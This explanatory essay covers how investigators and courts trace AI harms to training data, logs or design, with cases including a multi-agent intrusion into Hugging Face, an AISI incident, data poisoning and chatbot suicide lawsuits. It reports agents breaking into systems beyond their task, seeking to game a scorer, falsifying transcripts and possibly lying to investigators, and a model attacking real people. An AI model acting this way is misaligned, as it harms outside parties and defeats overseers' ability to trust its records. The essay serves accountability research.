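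Other comparisons are less favourable. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a training example can score highly because it shares a feature with the output other than the one being traced. A passage might rank high for the bromide answer because it is a short reply to a diet question. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out that open-ended text may combine facts and style from many examples, so there may be no single source.

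These scores are therefore useful for choosing which data to investigate, but an evaluator who wants to attribute harm to a particular dataset still needs to retrain the model. Retraining is much more practical for fine-tuning data, because fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the computing power of the original training. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical fraud case, the provider could repeat the fine-tuning without the suspect examples and check whether the model still steered clients toward the fraudulent product.

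### When a model repeats its training data

If the harm is copying, an evaluator can often trace it to training data without retraining the model. A model that produces several pages of a novel was almost certainly trained on text containing those pages, because it would practically never write them by chance. The same reasoning applies to a private person's name together with their address and phone number. Getting a model to reproduce such text is called extraction.

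Black-box access can be enough to trace a model's output to its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting thousands of words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost verbatim from all four commercial models tested. The longest unbroken passage from Gemini 2.5 Pro was 9,070 words, compared with 821 from GPT-4.1.

Token probabilities make the search faster because they reveal even passages the model is unlikely to output in a single run. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability of the next 50 by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens. They then moved 10 characters forward and repeated the calculation until they reached the end of the book.

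The study covered 200 books and 14 models. The table shows how much of two books lies in passages that a model would reproduce at least 1 percent of the time. All three models in the table had trained on both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models. There was hardly any evidence that the models had memorized his work, though the evidence would have been overwhelming for J. K. Rowling's. An average across many books can hide such differences. For example, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of passages sampled from the whole collection of books, but nearly all of *1984*.

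To check that they were not counting lucky guesses, the researchers tested books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage in the new novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* came near their 0.1 percent threshold.

Shorter passages are less reliable evidence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had the model OLMo 2 32B complete Wikipedia passages. It got the next 10 tokens exactly right for 7.54 percent of passages from its training data, and about a quarter as often for passages it had never seen. Many apparent extractions were therefore just predictable text. The paper recommends setting the probability threshold by running the same test on comparable text outside the training data. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages from books, the resulting thresholds were as low as 10⁻²⁷.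 Token probabilities can thus show that a model has memorized a passage that no user will see. This may matter to a court deciding whether the model itself is a copy, but it is not evidence that anyone received a copy.

Extraction also doesn't show where the developer got the text. The model Phi 4 was not trained on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but it could still complete parts of the book. Those parts were quotations from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which are widely available online. Similarly, a newspaper article that a model can reproduce may have come from one of the many sites that copied it.

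### Testing for a single document

Models cannot recite most of what they train on. To check whether a model trained on a document it cannot recite, researchers use membership inference, which looks for subtler signs, usually that the model predicts the document's words unexpectedly well. Membership can itself be sensitive. If a developer trained a model on the records of psychiatric patients, showing that someone's record was among them would reveal that the person had been a patient.

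To persuade a court, the document's owner has to show that the test has a low false-positive rate, meaning that it would rarely give a positive result for a model that had not been trained on the document. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that the owner cannot show this for a commercial model. The owner would need to know how the same model would respond to the document if it had never been trained on it, and outsiders can't train that version of the model.

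The usual substitutes have flaws. The owner might compare the document with articles written after the model was trained, but those cover different events, which alone may make them harder for the model to predict. Unpublished drafts are closer in content, but once a document is published, other web pages discuss it, and the model may be trained on those. Zhang and colleagues imagine that Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on the novels would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include reviews, news stories and fan sites about Harry Potter.

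One sound way to detect training on a text is to plant a marker in it before publication. A newspaper could add a random number to each article, in a place where only automated collectors would read it. Evaluators could later test whether the real number is among the k most predictable to the model out of N possible numbers. The test's false-positive rate is at most k/N, so a rank in the top 10 of 1,000 would happen by chance no more than 1 percent of the time. Watermarks in the wording work similarly. Neither method helps someone who published without a marker and discovers the harm afterwards.

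Banaei and colleagues had a comparison model, which outsiders lack. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to add to OLMo's training. They used the institute's own model, which had not seen the additions, to measure how predictable each document was without that training. Even so, at a 1 percent false positive rate, their main test identified only 3.8 percent of the documents that their model had seen once. An improved score with separate thresholds for each type of document raised this to 31.4 percent. Without a comparison model, the tests did little better than guessing.

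Repetition made detection much easier. For papers from the research site arXiv, the test identified most documents once the model had trained on them somewhere between four and eight times. Combining documents also helped, and 13 pairs were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. A newspaper with thousands of articles therefore has a far better chance of detecting their use than a patient with one leaked record. But the newspaper would still need matching articles that the developer had not used, and a similar model for comparison.

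In the same experiment, arXiv papers that the researchers had left out also became easier to predict, apparently because the model had trained on similar papers. This effect was larger than the extra gain from training on a paper itself. Someone who simply compared the two models would have wrongly concluded that the researchers had trained on the omitted papers.

### The New York Times and OpenAI

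An outsider who can search the training data doesn't need membership inference. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and in February 2024 requested documents about the use of its work in training. OpenAI agreed to let the plaintiffs inspect the data. At a hearing that September, OpenAI said it had no tools to search the data efficiently and proposed that the plaintiffs search it on laptops in a supervised room in San Francisco. The court ordered this arrangement.

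In July 2026 the Times and its co-plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI. Their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) alleges that the company could search both its training data and ChatGPT's logs all along, and had already looked for their articles. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

The plaintiffs wanted the logs to find out how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles for users. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that the Times initially demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute narrowed to 20 million, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected that this would invade users' privacy and offered to search for the relevant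 conversations itself. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that a magistrate judge rejected that offer and the district judge upheld the decision. OpenAI then put the conversations through a process meant to remove identifying details and handed them over.

OpenAI says in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in September, that its expert found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million, and that the plaintiffs' experts found similar or lower rates. At 1.2 per million, the 1.4 billion conversations would contain about 1,700 copies. The plaintiffs' experts also deliberately tried to extract articles, using more than 250 million prompts and access to non-public models. OpenAI says they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of those plaintiffs'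 works.

These figures are one side's account, and the plaintiffs dispute the sample. They allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions that the plaintiffs had selected, and removed so much text that the logs were "unusable". A random sample can only represent the conversations available for sampling. The date of a conversation also matters, because OpenAI at some point added a filter to block such copying. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the filter.

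In September, OpenAI and the publishers suing it both asked for a ruling without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported in early November that the publishers, who claim 10.8 million works, were still waiting for the ruling. The main legal question is whether training on the articles was fair use, an exception to copyright.

The 24 copies found in 20 million logged conversations are weak evidence of how many articles OpenAI used for training, and a complete list of those articles would not show how often users received copies. Neither the logs nor the training data would show whether ChatGPT reduced the newspapers' readership. An economist hired by OpenAI studied this using individuals' browsing data and found that starting to use ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to several of the plaintiffs' sites. The plaintiffs' experts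 criticize that analysis.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

Sometimes every training record is accurate, but the developer trained the system to predict the wrong thing. Hospitals in the United States use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such score at a large teaching hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

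Researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected, the share of selected patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

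The software did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, in part because they had less access to care. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an evaluator who checked only the accuracy of those predictions would have found nothing wrong.

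Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause because they knew the training target and had the patients' medical records. They then tested it by training new models on the same patients. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. This is a retraining test in which S is the choice of target instead of a set of examples, and it was practical because the models were small. The developer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

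The researchers did not need the original model's weights. Someone with only the weights could have spent months tracing how each diagnosis affected the model's output without learning that "risk" meant cost.

### What reading the data can reveal

LAION, a German nonprofit, has published lists of links to billions of captioned images, which developers have used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Because the lists were public, outsiders could inspect them without permission. In 2021 Abeba Birhane and colleagues found that searching a list of 400 million images for harmless terms relating to women often returned pornography. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse in a larger list, LAION-5B, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the list.

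Including those images in the training data harmed the children in them, and examining the data was enough to prove it. Whether the images also made any generator more likely to produce abusive material is a separate question. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, but noted that a model could also produce such material by combining what it had learned separately about children and about sex. Telling these explanations apart would require retraining the model without the images.

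A later study by Birhane and colleagues, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), shows why the contents of a dataset are a poor guide to its effects. It compared image-recognition models trained on 400 million and on 2 billion LAION images. The bigger dataset raised the probability of labelling a photograph of a Black man "criminal" by 65 percent in the larger models but lowered it by 20 percent in the smaller ones.

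Sometimes a reader can find nothing in the training data that explains a model's behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model with harmful tendencies passed on those tendencies too, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

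Neither people nor AI systems that inspected the data could reliably detect the trait. But the effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins, which suggests that the numbers carried traces of the first model's weights rather than a hidden meaning that a reader could decode. An investigator would therefore benefit most from a record of which model wrote the data. They could then fine-tune one copy of the model on the suspect numbers and another on numbers from an unaltered model, and compare the two. In the contest over the hidden objective, by contrast, a text search of the training data could find documents describing the flaws that the model exploited.

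A harmful effect can also depend on data that are harmless by themselves. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data with little effect alone could create a hidden backdoor in small models when combined with clean, contrasting data. The contrast may help the model learn when to misbehave.

Suppose a model misbehaves in response to a secret phrase 2 percent of the time if trained only on poisoned examples, never if trained only on clean ones, and 60 percent of the time if trained on both. By the retraining definition, the poisoned examples have an effect of 60 percentage points and the clean ones 58, so both are but-for causes, and their effects add up to more than the 60 percent misbehaviour rate. Influence functions add up the effects of individual examples, so their estimates can be badly wrong in a case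 like this. An investigator who retrained the model on only the poisoned examples would see almost no misbehaviour and might wrongly conclude that those examples weren't a cause.

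## Can logs explain what an AI agent did?

Investigators have to know what an AI system did before they can ask what in its training led it to cause harm. With agents, that can be hard to work out even with the logs. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software when about 700 of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents broke into parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

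OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and what they could not check.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in credits to run its models. They had two main sources. One was a copy of the improvised message board the agents had used to communicate, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the raw reasoning it wrote before acting. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

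OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records dated from 7 July or later. According to Redwood Research's summary, the agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. It excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could redact any information not already public, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

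The investigators could not run the unreleased research model that powered about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could run the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

They received the records in stages:

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could do |
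|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Write a first report without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | Sort the messages by type and study how agents reasoned about ethics |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200, partly overlapping with the first set | Trace nearly every message to its author and reconstruct the agents' joint projects |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They found the transcript for only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of the activity. On the third visit, the investigators tried again with 100 messages and found the exact action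 that had produced 93 of them.

Any evaluator who receives a selection of logs should run a test like this. Logs selected by searching for signs of an attack may leave out agents that read the same messages but did not join the attack, and the evaluator needs those agents for comparison.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. It wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much for three people to check. In one case it left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and in another it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it lied to them.

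Some critics thought this unacceptable because the method would fail if the models were colluding. But the team could not have covered the material in six days without AI. An open model from another developer, running on OpenAI's computers, could have provided a second reading. Critics also objected to the narrow terms, though others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when the records were incomplete.

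### Who did what, and when

The sequence of events is the best-supported part of the report. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data by using one specified software flaw. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a software store shared by all the agents. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there.

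On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online. Early the next morning, it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon agents were running their own code there. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already using the board joined in. Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators never learned, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

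The transcripts did not record the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error that large can make an effect appear to come before its cause. One event seemed to have happened before the message board existed, but the investigators now think this was a mistake.

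The records also point to causes outside the models. The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat, and the agents were wrong about how OpenAI would score them. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They did not submit these answers because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI used no such scorer. Had the agents known this, they could have submitted their answers and finished two days before the attack, and they might never have targeted Hugging Face.

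That claim is counterfactual, and the logs contain no run in which the agents knew how the scoring worked. The same problem affects the report's conclusion that the agents achieved things together that none could have done alone, which Wijk and colleagues acknowledge is hard to judge without more experiments. The agents also read one another's messages, so 700 decisions to join are much weaker evidence about the model's tendencies than 700 separate runs would be.

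### The reasons the agents gave

GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the motives that 100 agents wrote down as they joined the attack during its busiest hour, and an agent could have several. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 percent. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

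OpenAI's own technical report differs somewhat, describing the attack as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their tasks. It says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents wanted to find out how to fool the scorer, since many were already sure that their tasks were impossible. The difference matters for prevention because keeping solutions away from the agents would remove the motive in OpenAI's account, but would do little about agents that were trying to cheat on a task with no solution.

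Both accounts rely on the agents' written reasoning, which is better evidence that an agent had the relevant information when it acted than of why it acted. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", then that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. It could hardly have written that without having picked up the limits of its task. But it might have continued even if no other agents had been involved, so the reasons it gave may not explain why it did.

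A model's written reasoning is less reliable if the model has learned to write it for an audience. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, which should reduce that risk. The investigators also searched for agents that had shaped their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none.

The agents' reasoning is often hard to interpret because they wrote in a clipped shorthand, and the investigators mark parts of their own paraphrases as guesses. GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries tended to be written from the viewpoint of the agent they described. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked for a second review, which suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved it.

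Investigators can establish what the agents did more easily than why they did it. In the roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

### Logs that the agents could reach

The agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious, but their first search for deception had missed them, and they cannot rule out subtler ones.

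Companies should record what agents do on a separate system that the agents cannot access, and promptly send a copy to someone independent. A signed hash of the log would not be enough, because the log could already be false when someone signs it.

The message board raises a similar concern. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but the company says that by 19 July agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that stored it. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw no attempt succeed, and they think significant changes are unlikely.

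The investigators could partly check the logs against records that the agents did not control. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. In future incidents, investigators should ask the victim for its logs as early as possible, since these may be the only records that neither the agents nor their developer could have altered.

### Testing an excuse by replay

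Replay can test the reasons an agent gives, as it did after the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the hacking exercise was run 122 times with several models, and that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 runs. By Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of these, in 43 runs, which would leave one in the 79 runs with other models. If the conditions were otherwise the same, the rate was about 1 percent with other models and 21 percent with Mythos 5, which is good evidence that something about Mythos 5 contributed.

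The logs did not establish whether the model believed its excuse that the targets were part of a simulation. AISI wrote in its technical report, which the blogger Simon Willison quotes, that it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that the targets were real people.

If the model attacked only because it mistakenly believed the target was not a real, unrelated person, then adding one statement to a simulated replay to correct that belief should have lowered the attack rate. AISI (2026) reports that the rate did not fall, so the mistaken belief was probably not a but-for cause of the attacks.

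A replay supports such a conclusion more firmly when it includes more runs. Suppose the model attacks in 40 of 100 runs without the statement and 41 of 100 with it. The statement could still have lowered the true attack rate by as much as 13 percentage points, with chance hiding the drop. With 1,000 runs of each kind and the same rates, the largest plausible drop would be about 3 points.

The AISI replay also has a weakness that is hard to avoid, because in the simulated copy the excuse was true and the added statement was false. A model that could tell it was in a simulation might ignore the statement, even if it would spare a person it believed was real. But Järviniemi and colleagues also rejected the excuse on other grounds, including the model's own answers about whom an attack would harm. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the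 model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their advice seems right, because in July the model came to the same conclusion about people who were real.

This is also the clearest evidence that an agent's reasoning may not explain its behaviour. An investigator who had only the July transcripts might have blamed a misunderstanding and recommended clearer instructions, which the replay suggests would not have prevented the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, so investigators of the Hugging Face attack also have reason to be cautious about the agents' stated motives.

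An evaluator could use the same method on the Hugging Face attack:

| Suspected cause | What to change | What the evaluator needs besides the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Give the agent a task it can solve | The original model |
| Mistaken belief about scoring | Tell the agent that only the answer counts | The original model |
| Other agents' example | Remove their messages about the attack | The original model |
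| Habits learned in training | Retrain the model without the episodes that taught them | Training data, training code and computing power |

The transcripts contain the starting points for the first three experiments, but the investigators lacked the research model needed to run them. They might have tried the experiments on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results might not apply to the research model. OpenAI had good reason to lock the research model away, but it encrypted the model rather than deleting it, so it could presumably restore it for a replay on computers with no outside connection. Even then, replaying single decisions would not show how the whole attack would have gone, because hundreds of agents were influencing one another.

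### What in training produced the behaviour

A replay can rule out a cause in the situation, but it cannot show how a model came to behave as it did. Wijk and colleagues had no remit to investigate that question, but OpenAI's report contains some clues.

On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get internet access through the shared software store, but accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent with a similar problem deliberately left a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to reply, and by 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet. OpenAI says it trained the research model while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet through the store.

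One explanation is that agents that used the board completed more tasks, so training rewarded the habit. An OpenAI researcher gave the investigators another, saying that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI's list of lessons includes persistence, which it says is valuable but can make misalignment worse, and reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. All of these could have contributed.

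An evaluator with the training records could check whether episodes that used the board earned higher scores. The next step would be to put versions of the model saved before and after May in the same situation. If the later versions looked for other agents to cooperate with far more often, something that happened between the two saves caused the change, but it might not have been the board, because the rest of the training continued at the same time. To isolate the board's effect, OpenAI would have to retrain the model from the earlier version without the episodes that used the board. OpenAI redacted some of what the investigators had written about how it trained and used the model, so outsiders cannot judge how practical this retraining would be.

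Some of the causes were decisions by OpenAI's staff. Staff traced a 27 June security alert to agents that were using the store as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July, the company took it offline, fixed some of its weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not realise at the time that the message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

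If OpenAI had stopped the tests in June, the July attack would presumably not have happened, so the decision to continue was also a but-for cause. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But Wijk and colleagues did not see the company's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

### METR's call for root-cause investigations

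On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for independent investigations after incidents of this kind. As The Decoder describes it, investigators would first establish how the agents behaved, including whether they deceived people, colluded, or would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause by trying to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and find out whether it had emerged suddenly. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

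METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read full transcripts, interview staff, search the training data automatically for similar behaviour, and run experiments with parts of the training removed. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner. At OpenAI, METR's team got the interviews and most of the transcripts from the relevant period, but did not get access to the main model or the training data.

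Anthropic has investigated some incidents itself. In four cases, Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched its transcripts for similar cases, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no others as severe. The false instruction is an obvious possible cause, but given AISI's result, someone would need to replay the four cases to find out whether correcting it would have prevented the behaviour.

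METR now has better access to Anthropic than it had to OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Five days later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they had agreed to do the work before that arrangement and used only the risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did use deep access to examine how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR does not appear to have published a root-cause investigation of any Anthropic incident.

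## Can an injured person prove the cause without the company's evidence?

OpenAI voluntarily gave METR's investigators access, but an injured person or a bereaved family usually has to get a company's records through a court. To win a lawsuit, they generally have to prove that the product was defective or the company careless, and that the defect or carelessness caused harm. In California, jurors decide whether it was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, which normally excludes anything that made no difference to the outcome.

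*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims over chatbots will depend on causation. It adds that strict product liability may not apply to language models because courts have usually treated software as a service.

### What Adam Raine's parents could find out

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices, and they sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* quotes ChatGPT discussing suicide methods with him and offering to help write a note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it.

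That last exchange may be the most important for proving causation, because it suggests how a different reply could have changed what happened. He might have left the sign, and a parent might have seen it. His parents can make this argument without knowing anything about the model's internals.

Other parts of their case depend on evidence that they don't have:

| Evidence | Who usually has it | What it can help to show |
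|---|---|---|
| The conversations | The company, and the family if they can open the account | What the user and the chatbot wrote |
| Medical records, messages to friends, witnesses | The family, doctors and friends | The person's state of mind and other possible causes |
| Published rules and test results | Anyone | How the company wanted the model to behave, and some known weaknesses |
| Safety scores and alerts from the time | The company | What its systems detected and whether staff knew |
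| Model version, system prompt and design records | The company | Which part of the system produced a reply |
| Other users' conversations | The company | How often the chatbot gave similar replies |
| Other users' deaths | Coroners, health authorities and families | Whether use of the chatbot goes with a higher death rate |

The complaint says that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but gave the last image Adam sent a score of zero. OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers, so anyone with the conversations can calculate such scores. But the conversations don't show whether the live system produced the same scores at the time or whether anyone at OpenAI saw them.

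Adam's parents also rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. According to the complaint, the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to engage with self-harm until May 2024, when the first Model Spec required it to stay in the conversation and offer crisis resources. A revision in February 2025 removed suicide and self-harm from the list of disallowed content. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

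This sequence fits the parents' account, but a boy whose condition was worsening for other reasons might also have turned to the chatbot more. The published rules do not show when or how OpenAI changed the model he was using. An evaluator would have to replay his conversations on the model versions from before and after the revision to find out whether it mattered, and only OpenAI can supply those versions.

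OpenAI's published test results give the complaint stronger support. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests, but scored 73.5 percent in tests with longer conversations. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. This is good evidence of a general weakness, and Adam's conversations can show whether it appeared in his case.

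The complaint has to rely on allegations "on information and belief" about what OpenAI knew internally. Plaintiffs use this legal phrase for claims they believe but cannot yet prove. One such claim is that the company's own data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental-health crises after May 2024.

Other cases depend on what the company knew. The *Complaint* (2026) in Doe v. OpenAI alleges that an automated system flagged a user for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and deactivated his account. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company's records could support or undermine that defence. But proof that OpenAI knew of a danger would not show that acting on it would have prevented the harm.

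### Where the chatbot cases stand

No jury has decided whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI in California and paused them until the courts assigned a trial judge (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The Raines' suit is among the coordinated cases. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the new judge was still appointing lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

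An earlier case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, ended without a ruling on what caused the harm. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's free-speech defence at that stage. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle. A settlement can compensate a family, but the public does not learn what a trial would have revealed about the cause.

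Government lawsuits may bring out more evidence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. State attorneys general can usually demand documents before they sue, and a consumer-protection claim usually doesn't require proof that the company caused a particular death. Families might later be able to use the evidence these officials find.

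### The defence that something else was the cause

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI said that a full reading of the chat history showed that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It also said he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)), and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Insurance Journal, 2025). The parents' own complaint quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

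An earlier risk does not rule out a later cause. In the probability-of-causation formula, Adam's comparison group would be teenagers with the same history who did not use the chatbot. These invented figures show how much depends on the way the chatbot affects such people:

| Group | Deaths per 100,000 a year without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier suicidal thoughts | 5 | 15 | 67% |
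| Earlier suicidal thoughts, chatbot adds the same 10 deaths | 100 | 110 | 9% |
| Earlier suicidal thoughts, chatbot triples the risk | 100 | 300 | 67% |

OpenAI's argument is strong if the chatbot adds the same small risk for everyone, but it fails if the chatbot multiplies the risk a person already has. In that case, vulnerable users account for most of the deaths it causes. Nobody has the real figures. OpenAI could count how many users talk about suicide, but it usually doesn't learn which of them die.

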